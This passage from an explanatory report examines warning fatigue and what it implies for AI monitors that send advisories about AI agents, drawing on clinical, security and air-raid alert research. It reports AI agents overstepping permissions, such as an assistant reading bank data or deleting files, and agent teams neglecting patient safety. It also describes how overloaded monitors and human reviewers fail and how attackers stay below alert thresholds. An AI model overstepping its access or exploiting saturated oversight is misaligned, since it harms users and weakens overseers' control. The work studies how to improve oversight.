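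Finding the right person to contact is still difficult. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding reliable contact details at the scale of modern scanning as a continuing challenge. This should be easier for AI assistants, because one company usually maintains the software for all its users, so a single report could protect them all. The monitor's makers should find out who handles such reports before they have one to send.

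### From delivery to repair

A warning can reach the right organisation and still achieve nothing. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018) warned the owners of more than 20,000 websites about one of two faults. Some sites exposed their program code and its history to the public, and others ran an outdated version of WordPress, a popular program for building websites. One version of the warning email contained an image that recorded when someone opened the message, so the researchers could see at what stage people stopped responding.

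| Stage | Sites with exposed code | Outdated WordPress sites |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sent the email | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Someone opened it | 490 | 642 |
| Someone then opened the full report | 129 | 96 |
| Owner repaired the fault after that | 96 | 32 |

Most of the loss occurred before recipients read the report. The figures for opened emails are minimums, because some email programs block the images used to track opening. Among owners who read the report, 74% of those with exposed code repaired it, but only 33% of those with WordPress sites updated them. The first group probably had more technical skill, and many of the WordPress sites seemed poorly maintained. The researchers later asked WordPress owners who had read the report why they had not acted. Only 15 replied, and six of them did not think the repair was necessary. Others were not responsible for the site's content or feared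 that an update would break something else.

Responses also varied by mailbox. For sites with exposed code, people opened more emails sent to general "info" addresses than emails sent to "abuse" or "webmaster" addresses. But only 12% of the opened "info" emails led to a visit to the report, compared with 29% for "abuse" and 26% for "webmaster". A receptionist may open a warning without understanding it, so a high opening rate is weak evidence that the warning has reached someone who can use it.

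Stock and his co-authors then tried to contact 364 unresponsive sites by post, phone, social media, web forms and email addresses they had looked up by hand. About 60 hours of work led to 19 repairs. None of the 91 emails got a response. Phone calls did comparatively well, and a quarter of those about exposed code led someone to open the report.

Letters were more successful in a later experiment. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* describes a randomised test on 4,754 websites with a data-protection fault that exposed their owners to legal liability. Maass (2021) reports in the slides for the study that after the first round of messages, 93.0% of unwarned sites still had the fault, compared with 66.3% of those sent an email and 55.6% of those sent a letter. The next table gives the share of sites repaired in this and the two earlier website experiments.

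| Experiment and fault | Repaired after a warning | Repaired without one |
|---|---|---|
| *Hey, You Have a Problem*: old WordPress flaws | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| *Hey, You Have a Problem*: flaws in a site's scripts | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Stock and colleagues: exposed code | about 24% | 13% |
| Stock and colleagues: outdated WordPress | about 17% | 14% |
| Maass: data-protection fault, after the first round | 34% by email, 44% by letter | 7% |

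Warnings clearly cause repairs, but in every row of the table most sites were still unrepaired. The data-protection experiment continued after the first round, and its most successful group reached a final repair rate of 76.3%, according to *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. Without a control group, the WordPress repair rate of 25.8% would look like a success, although nearly all of those owners would have updated anyway.

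Mentioning legal consequences for the recipient made a large difference in the data-protection experiment. After a first message that mentioned only privacy, 69.6% of sites still had the fault, compared with 50.1% after one that cited European data-protection law and the possible fine. Maass also asks whether such messages cause too much stress. An AI monitor could cite a developer's legal duties in the same way, if the law applies.

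The evidence on senders is less consistent. After the first round, the share still unrepaired ranged only from 55.0% when the letters and emails came from a university law group to 61.4% when they came from computer scientists. In a survey by Stock and his co-authors, several website owners said they had distrusted a university they had never heard of, and some took the link in the email for phishing. But they also cite an earlier experiment in which the sender's reputation had no effect on repairs. A developer who receives an unexpected email from an unfamiliar AI monitor may well be just as suspicious, which is another reason to put the evidence in the advisory itself.

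More detailed warnings probably help, though the evidence is weak. In the study by Li and colleagues, detailed emails led to about 55% more repairs than brief ones after two days, but the gap later narrowed and was not statistically significant. Translating the emails into German or Dutch made them less effective, perhaps because recipients found it odd for an American university to write in their language. A second round of warnings a month later had no effect. Stock's team did see more repairs after sending a first reminder at two weeks, but a second reminder added none.

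### Supervisors with more alerts than time

A company that supervises many AI agents will need people to investigate alerts about them. Security operations centres already do this for computer networks. Software flags possible attacks, junior analysts make a first check, and senior analysts investigate what remains. An analyst gets a continuous stream of warnings, whereas a website owner may get one a year.

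Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large security operations centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. The rest were not necessarily errors, since an alert may correctly report a harmless event, such as an employee logging in from abroad while on holiday. But at that rate, if a centre received 10,000 alerts a day and each took one minute to check, analysts would spend about 167 hours a day to find one linked to a true attack.

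Analysts therefore take shortcuts. They write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skim for those marked severe, or rely too heavily on the software's severity score. An attacker who knows this can try to stay below the severity level that analysts check. A supervisor of travel assistants could make the same mistake by hiding every "read-only" alert, including the one about bank transactions.

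Ndichu and his co-authors reviewed 87 core studies of AI systems that filter, rank, group or explain alerts for analysts. In the invented centre with 10,000 alerts a day, a filter that removed 99% of the harmless ones would leave about 100, which one analyst could check in under two hours. If it also removed 5% of the true ones, the centre would miss one about every 20 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the overworked analysts were missing without the filter.

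Few of the 87 studies can answer that question. Only a small subset tested a system in a working centre or used evidence from one, and not all of those tests included analysts. Most work on grouping alerts into incidents used public test data or simulations, which can show that a filter sorts old alerts correctly, but not that analysts will trust it, notice its mistakes or make better decisions at the end of a shift. The survey lists three measures of alert fatigue: false positives, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, and the decline in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. Companies that plan to supervise AI agents with AI filters should measure all three.

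### When AI makes reports cheap

Developers face a similar problem now that anyone can use AI to write a convincing report of a software fault. One example is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI-written text. Only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four members of a seven-person security team half an hour or more, so the team spent at least 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability it learned of. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

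AI also produced some very useful reports. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl's developers a long list of suspected faults that AI tools had helped find, and it led to about 50 fixes. Rejecting everything written with AI would therefore be a mistake. But writing a report now takes almost no effort, while checking one still takes a skilled person's time, so someone who sends an AI-written advisory should first do as much of that checking as possible, for example by reproducing the fault.

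Correct reports create work too. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, November 2026) describes how AI tools uncover flaws that companies and public bodies then race to patch before attackers can use them. Hurried patches can cause new failures. The article followed a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and elsewhere. The American government said the outages showed no sign of being linked. The director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to this kind of patching.

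Even if every report is true, developers may be limited by how fast they can make repairs safely. A single advisory that identified why the travel assistant opens bank tabs, and listed 500 cases as evidence, would be much more useful to them than 500 separate advisories. The advisory should also state how urgent the repair is, so that developers know whether they have time to test it.

### When everyone is responsible

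Even when a team has the power and time to act on a warning, each member may leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found it in teams of AI agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and stay under a cost limit, but no program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

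In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did notice. Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted statistically for those three behaviours.

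Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the teams' average score by 26 points. Adding a shared document that set out the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points. The lead knew what to look for and could fix problems caused by any agent.

These results are good evidence about how to organise AI monitors, but all the models came from Anthropic's Claude family, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly in a second task, a news recommender. If several agents monitor the travel assistant, one of them should have the explicit job of checking the whole booking and the authority to block it.

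These results are much weaker evidence about human teams. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on people but tested only AI agents. The agents may have kept to their assigned parts because training teaches models to follow instructions closely. An employee may stay silent for other reasons, such as fear of blame or the assumption that a colleague has already replied. The size of the improvement could therefore be quite different in an office.

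The human evidence points the same way. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% sought help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The students were strangers in an emergency, so the result may not apply to colleagues who share an inbox. But three of the 15 website owners who answered Stock's follow-up knew nothing about the warning, although someone at their organisation had opened the report.

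An employer that provides the travel assistant should therefore name one person to receive advisories about it, with a deputy for absences, and give both the power to suspend the assistant. If neither acknowledges an urgent advisory within an hour, the monitor could suspend the assistant's access to bank accounts until someone does.

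## Scale: what warning fatigue predicts for mass deployment

Naming one person to receive advisories works only while that person can keep up with them. The argument that people will eventually fail to keep up has four premises:

1. Advisories will multiply as people use more agents and more monitors.
2. Human attention will not grow to match.
3. Most advisories will be false or minor.
4. People respond less as they see more warnings, and the weaker response spreads to messages that look similar.

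The argument from warning fatigue is that beyond some volume, more warnings protect people less. This could mean only that each extra warning does less good than the one before, which would be a reason to ration them. It could also mean that the total harm prevented goes down, so people would be safer with fewer warnings. Only the second claim would show that fatigue defeats the purpose of AI-written advisories, and it needs much more evidence than the first.

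### More advisories for the same attention

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of agents can fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. At one intervention every ten steps, an agent that took 1,000 steps a day would need a person 100 times a day.

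The travel monitor gave about 483 warnings per 100,000 actions. At that rate, someone who only books holidays would rarely see one, but someone whose agents took 1,000 actions a day would see about five a day. The students in the app-store experiment saw about that many a day, and those whose warning never changed became much less careful within three weeks.

More detections need not mean more messages, however, because software can merge a thousand reports of the same fault, and one repair by the developer can end them all. A company that runs both the agents and the monitor could easily do both. But a user with assistants from five companies may hear from five monitors, and none of the companies suffers when its messages draw the user's attention away from the others'. Detections will almost certainly multiply, and messages to people probably will too unless someone limits them.

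The premise about attention is right for an individual user but too pessimistic for a whole system, because organisations can hire reviewers and use attention better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns in data gathered over days or weeks. If developers fix a problem they find this way, users don't each have to decide how to respond to it.

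A person's attention may even shrink over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems erodes the vigilance and skill needed to oversee them, although much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation. Salerno and colleagues interviewed software practitioners, who described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

### Whether most advisories will be false or minor

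At the error rates used earlier, 17% of the travel monitor's warnings are true when 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. For half of them to be true, the monitor would have to cut the share of harmless actions it flags from 0.4% to about 0.08%. Better models may well achieve that, but they also make assistants behave better, which lowers the share of warnings that are true. If dangerous actions become ten times rarer and the monitor stays the same, only 2% of its warnings will be true, and users will have less reason to believe each one.

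This reasoning applies to alerts about single actions that a monitor has to judge in seconds, but much less to advisories about past behaviour, because the publisher can check the logs first. Careful checking would require skilled people, but it could make the publisher right nearly every time, as the browser makers were about malware.

Minor warnings are harder to eliminate than false ones. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large American hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per patient admission. A later review found 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant. An AI monitor could likewise correctly report that an assistant had read a saved postcode without being asked, and few people would care. Most real-time alerts will therefore probably be false or minor, but publishers of advisories can avoid this by checking their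 claims and leaving out the trivial ones.

### What volume does to clinicians

For years, medical record systems have interrupted doctors and nurses with alerts about drug interactions and reminders about vaccines and tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York responded to these messages from 2010 to mid-2013. In a year, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and accepted 19% of them, and received nearly 1,000 drug alerts and accepted almost none.

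Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

If each additional reminder per visit really causes a 30% drop in the acceptance rate, two reminders would produce 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, three would produce 1.47 times as many, and four would produce 1.37 times as many. Six would produce about as many as one. The best number would be about three, close to the 3.2 that the median clinician received, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows anywhere from two to five.

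This is the closest thing to a measured point beyond which more warnings achieve less, but the estimate is fragile. The study compared different clinicians, so those with more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having patients with more complicated problems. The researchers adjusted for how many illnesses patients had but could not measure every difference. The calculation also counts every accepted reminder equally, although one about cancer screening may matter far more than one about paperwork.

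The same study found little sign of habituation. Of the six new reminders with enough data to follow over time, only one had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was about flu vaccination, so the season probably explains the fall. But these clinicians already saw thousands of similar messages a year, and habituation can spread between messages that look alike, so a new reminder may have been less effective from its first day.

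Other medical evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a randomised trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. But an influential review and a later study found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

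Recent override rates vary just as much. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). In another Saudi study, *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, doctors accepted between 71% and 78% of medication alerts, depending on the type of visit, in a sample of 46,212.

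Doctors who override a warning may still be following its advice. In the hospital with the 92.2% override rate, the most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore advises managers to track response times, reasons for overrides and later harm to patients, rather than rely on a single override rate. Asking people whether they feel fatigued can also mislead. One doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue from the alerts because they were too poor to rely on.

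Relevant alerts can keep working for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that appeared when a patient's genes affected how the body handles certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of them each year from 2020 to 2024, with no downward trend, even though the number of alerts rose from 232 to 612 a year. These alerts were still rare, and each one concerned a particular patient and drug. The premise that people respond less to warnings as they see more of them is therefore too broad. Much of the decline seems to come from repetition and irrelevance, which usually increase with the number of warnings.

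Too many warnings can also make people switch them off altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews research in which some hospitals disabled alarms because earlier experience with them had exhausted the nurses. Users of AI agents do the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had set actions to be approved automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These reports don't measure how often automatic approval causes damage, but they show an effect of frequent warnings that click-through rates miss, because those rates exclude people who have turned warnings off.

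### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

People can become less responsive to repeated warnings even when their lives are at risk. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how far people moved in the minutes after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly at first, but by July to September their response had fallen substantially.

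Altitude data showed that people were also less likely to go down after an alert, so a switch to nearby underground shelters doesn't seem to explain the weaker response. The response fell almost as much among people who were away from home or already on the move, so it may not be fully explained by people staying indoors behind two walls, as the government advised.

People's response to alerts fell most where they had spent the most time under alert in the previous three weeks. It fell about equally in areas with many and few recent false alarms, so learning that many alerts were false probably does not explain the decline. This is good evidence that exposure itself weakens response, although alerts could not be assigned at random and a long war changes people in other ways.

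The researchers estimate that people's response to the alerts still prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of the number recorded. If people had kept responding as they did at the start, a further 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties, or roughly 290 to 540 people, could have been avoided. By these estimates, the alerts prevented at least twice as many casualties as fatigue caused.

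The response also partly recovered when the government added a nationwide warning based on highly credible intelligence. On those days, people responded about 50% more strongly than to similar alerts in the same period. An AI monitor could similarly reserve a special warning for near-certain cases.

### Which settings resemble AI advisories

| Setting | Similarity to AI advisories | Main difference |
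|---|---|---|
| Clinical reminders | They interrupt work, and many repeat or matter little | Clinicians have the training to judge them |
| Air-raid alerts | They look alike, and the recipient can rarely check them | Lives are at stake, and sheltering takes much more effort |
| Browser malware warnings | A program warns about another company's product | They are rare and almost always correct |
| App-store permissions | People decide what software may do with their data | Students were following an assigned rule |

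Clinical reminders are the best comparison for people who supervise agents all day, because clinicians also have to pick a few important messages out of a steady stream while doing something else. Browser warnings are a better comparison for someone who uses a travel assistant twice a year. The Ukrainian evidence is the most distant in subject matter, but it is very useful for showing that high stakes do not prevent fatigue.

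### When more warnings could do harm

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how a tiring reviewer could make extra oversight counterproductive. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, where C stands for capacity. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches a floor of 0.2. For review number n:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

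With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review, reaching 0.6 at the 45th and 0.2 at the 65th. It stays at 0.2 from then on, so the reviewer misses four in five dangerous actions.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by programming agents, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked. An AI model gave each action a risk score. Turan escalated actions above a chosen score to the simulated reviewer and let the rest run automatically. A dangerous action could therefore get through because its score was too low or the reviewer was tired.

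| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no people, so the simulation shows only what would happen if reviewers tired in this way. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study of real reviewers. The model's reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, whereas the people in the brain-scan study partly recovered overnight. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a far higher share than an ordinary user would encounter.

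The model is still useful for finding out what the argument depends on. Suppose one reviewer with a capacity of 25 receives all 483 of the travel monitor's warnings in a row, 83 of them true. The table compares this with showing the reviewer only the top 100, using Turan's fatigue curve and an invented ranking in which 60 of those 100 are true.

| Warnings shown | True warnings among them | Average reliability | Overreaches stopped |
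|---|---|---|---|
| All 483 | 83 | 27% | 23 |
| The 100 ranked highest | 60 | 56% | 33 |
| 100 chosen at random | 17 | 56% | 10 |

Showing fewer warnings helps only if the monitor is good at ranking true warnings above false ones. Here, the 100 highest-ranked warnings would have to include at least 41 of the 83 true ones to work better than showing all the warnings. Removing warnings at random makes things worse, because even a tired reviewer would have caught some of the dangerous actions that the removed warnings flagged.

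More warnings reduce total protection only if people tire of them and the extra warnings are much less likely to be true than the ones they distract from. The second condition is quite plausible, since lowering a monitor's threshold adds warnings backed by weaker evidence. But nobody knows at what volume the protection lost to fatigue would exceed the protection gained. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* notes that there is little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts even hospital prescribers can tolerate.

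### Ranking and grouping

The simplest remedy is to show only the important warnings. The American hospital with 48 alerts per admission later cut its alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. In another study, cited by Ancker and colleagues, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Part of this modest drop would have occurred even if nobody behaved differently, because the removed alerts were the ones people were most likely to override.

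Good ranking can greatly reduce the number of cases people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

A filter could hide a warning that matters. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a machine-learning filter that predicted which alerts doctors would override with 91% to 96% accuracy. That accuracy alone doesn't show that the filter would keep the important alerts. At the Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2% of alerts, a filter that predicted an override every time would be 92.2% accurate and would hide every alert. Doctors also disagree about which alerts are safe to remove.

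Grouping repeated warnings is safer, but it still loses some acceptances. After the clinicians in New York overrode a reminder, they accepted 12% of its later repeats about the same patient. Showing each reminder only once would have lost those acceptances. For drug alerts the figure was only 0.1%, so almost none would have been lost.

A monitor could also put minor warnings where they don't interrupt anyone, but people would then miss more of them. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians were much more responsive to alerts that interrupted them than to ones that didn't.

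### Predicting the user's answer

An AI system could also learn what a user usually allows and answer permission requests for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various invented situations. They built a model that combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people.

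The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but it would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When it answered only if it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Without a person's earlier answers, it was right 66.9% of the time. Granting every request would have been slightly more accurate, because people granted 69.3% of them.

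Newer models would probably predict better, but other problems would remain. People disagreed most about sensitive data, including passports and bank account details, so other users' choices are a poor guide in the cases where a mistake matters. The model also learns to repeat people's mistakes. When the assistant wrongly described data as necessary, people agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A perfect predictor would agree just as often, without giving the user a chance to notice the error.

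### Reusing approvals within limits

A person who has approved an action should not have to approve every similar one. The usual "Always Allow" button is much too broad, because permission to read one file may cover every file on the computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that records the limits of each approval. It checks where an action's data comes from, where the data is going, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. An action inside the limits goes ahead, and one that crosses them triggers a new prompt.

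In a test on 984 constructed sequences of actions, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions through without asking. The researchers then replayed 50 real sessions by six software developers. Of the 1,435 actions in these sessions, 291 crossed the limits of an earlier approval, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. A system that asked only at those crossings would show about six prompts per session, compared with 29 if it asked about every action.

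It missed 13 crossings, and it was weaker at enforcing rules that users wrote in their own words. In the constructed test, it blocked 86% of the sequences that broke such a rule when the agent used one service, and 74% when the agent used several. It could not apply the rule "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it could not tell insiders from outsiders.

Another gap is that ConLeash's limits do not include purpose. In the travel example, suppose the user lets the assistant read last month's bank transactions to find a hotel refund. If the assistant later reads the same transactions to estimate a budget, ConLeash would allow it without asking, because the data, the destination and the action are unchanged.

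People may also set the limits carelessly. Before the usability test, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. During the test, they gave lasting permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with the ordinary buttons. Those permissions were narrower, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, but a hasty choice would still apply to later actions.

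### Blocking and undoing

The monitor could block the actions it flags without asking the user. Per 100,000 actions, the example monitor would then stop 83 overreaches and 400 harmless actions without interrupting anyone. This is a good tradeoff when users rarely need the blocked action, such as a travel assistant accessing a bank account, but not when the harmless actions are the reason for using the assistant. Users also lose some control, because they may never learn what the monitor blocked or why a booking failed.

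Making an action reversible keeps more of that control. The assistant could move deleted files to a folder for 30 days, or hold a payment for an hour, and the user could step in if something looked wrong. For file damage, this is probably better than asking beforehand, because a missing file is much easier to understand than a command. In 31 of the reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files, so the user could not make an informed choice.

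But the user has to notice the problem before the time runs out, and some harm, such as a leak of bank records, is permanent. It is therefore best for the travel assistant to block bank access by default, make deletions and payments reversible, and keep warnings for the few remaining cases. Reducing the number of prompts is not enough alone. In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules saw far fewer prompts but also blocked less overreach.

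### Predictions for a large advisory service

Suppose a service monitors assistants for millions of people. The percentages below are judgements of how likely each prediction is to hold.

| Prediction | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| If users see about five identical-looking warnings a day, the share of true warnings they act on will fall by at least a fifth within three months | App-store experiment; Van Dijcke and colleagues | 85% |
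| If users see about one accurate warning a month, the share they act on will fall by less than five percentage points in six months | Chrome's certificate warnings | 75% |
| Fresh AI-written text in an unchanging frame will not prevent most of the decline among users who see several warnings a day | App-store experiment; tests in which people missed changed text | 70% |
| Removing the warnings least likely to be true will make people act on more of the true ones that remain | Ancker and colleagues; hospitals that removed alerts | 70% |
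| Warnings that look like ordinary chat messages will be weak from the first showing | Experiments on the spread of habituation | 75% |
| For people who see many warnings a day, showing all of them will prevent less harm in total than showing the top fifth | Turan's simulation; the fall in clinicians' acceptance | 50% |

Only the last prediction, if confirmed, would vindicate the argument about fatigue, and it has the weakest support. The simulation assumes its fatigue curve, the clinical study compared different people, and the Ukrainian alerts prevented many casualties despite fatigue. The prediction also depends on how well the monitor ranks its own warnings, which varies between monitors.

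A service that runs AI agents could use a field experiment to separate the benefit of good ranking from the benefit of fewer interruptions. It would recruit people whose agents take about 1,000 actions a day and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would see every warning, another would see the 20% that the monitor ranked highest, and the third would see a random 20%. Because the last two groups would see the same share of warnings, comparing them would isolate the effect of ranking.

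With users' consent, the service would plant one imitation overreach a month in each person's sessions. The monitor would handle it like any other action, so users in the groups with fewer warnings would sometimes not be warned about it. The main result would be the share of all planted overreaches that went through, whether the user allowed them or never saw a warning. Counting only the warnings that people saw would leave out the overreaches that went through without one, which are the main drawback of showing fewer warnings. The service would also plant harmless requests to check that people had not started refusing everything. In all three groups, it would block real actions that could cause serious harm.

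The experiment would need about 1,530 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 55% in any one month. It should last a year, because studies of warnings have rarely followed people that long, and it should count people who turn the monitor off as unprotected. At the end, everyone would see an unfamiliar security warning from another program, which would show whether the weaker response had spread to other warnings. If the people who saw every warning were still stopping more of the planted overreach than those who saw only the top fifth, the claim that more warnings protect people less would be wrong at that volume.
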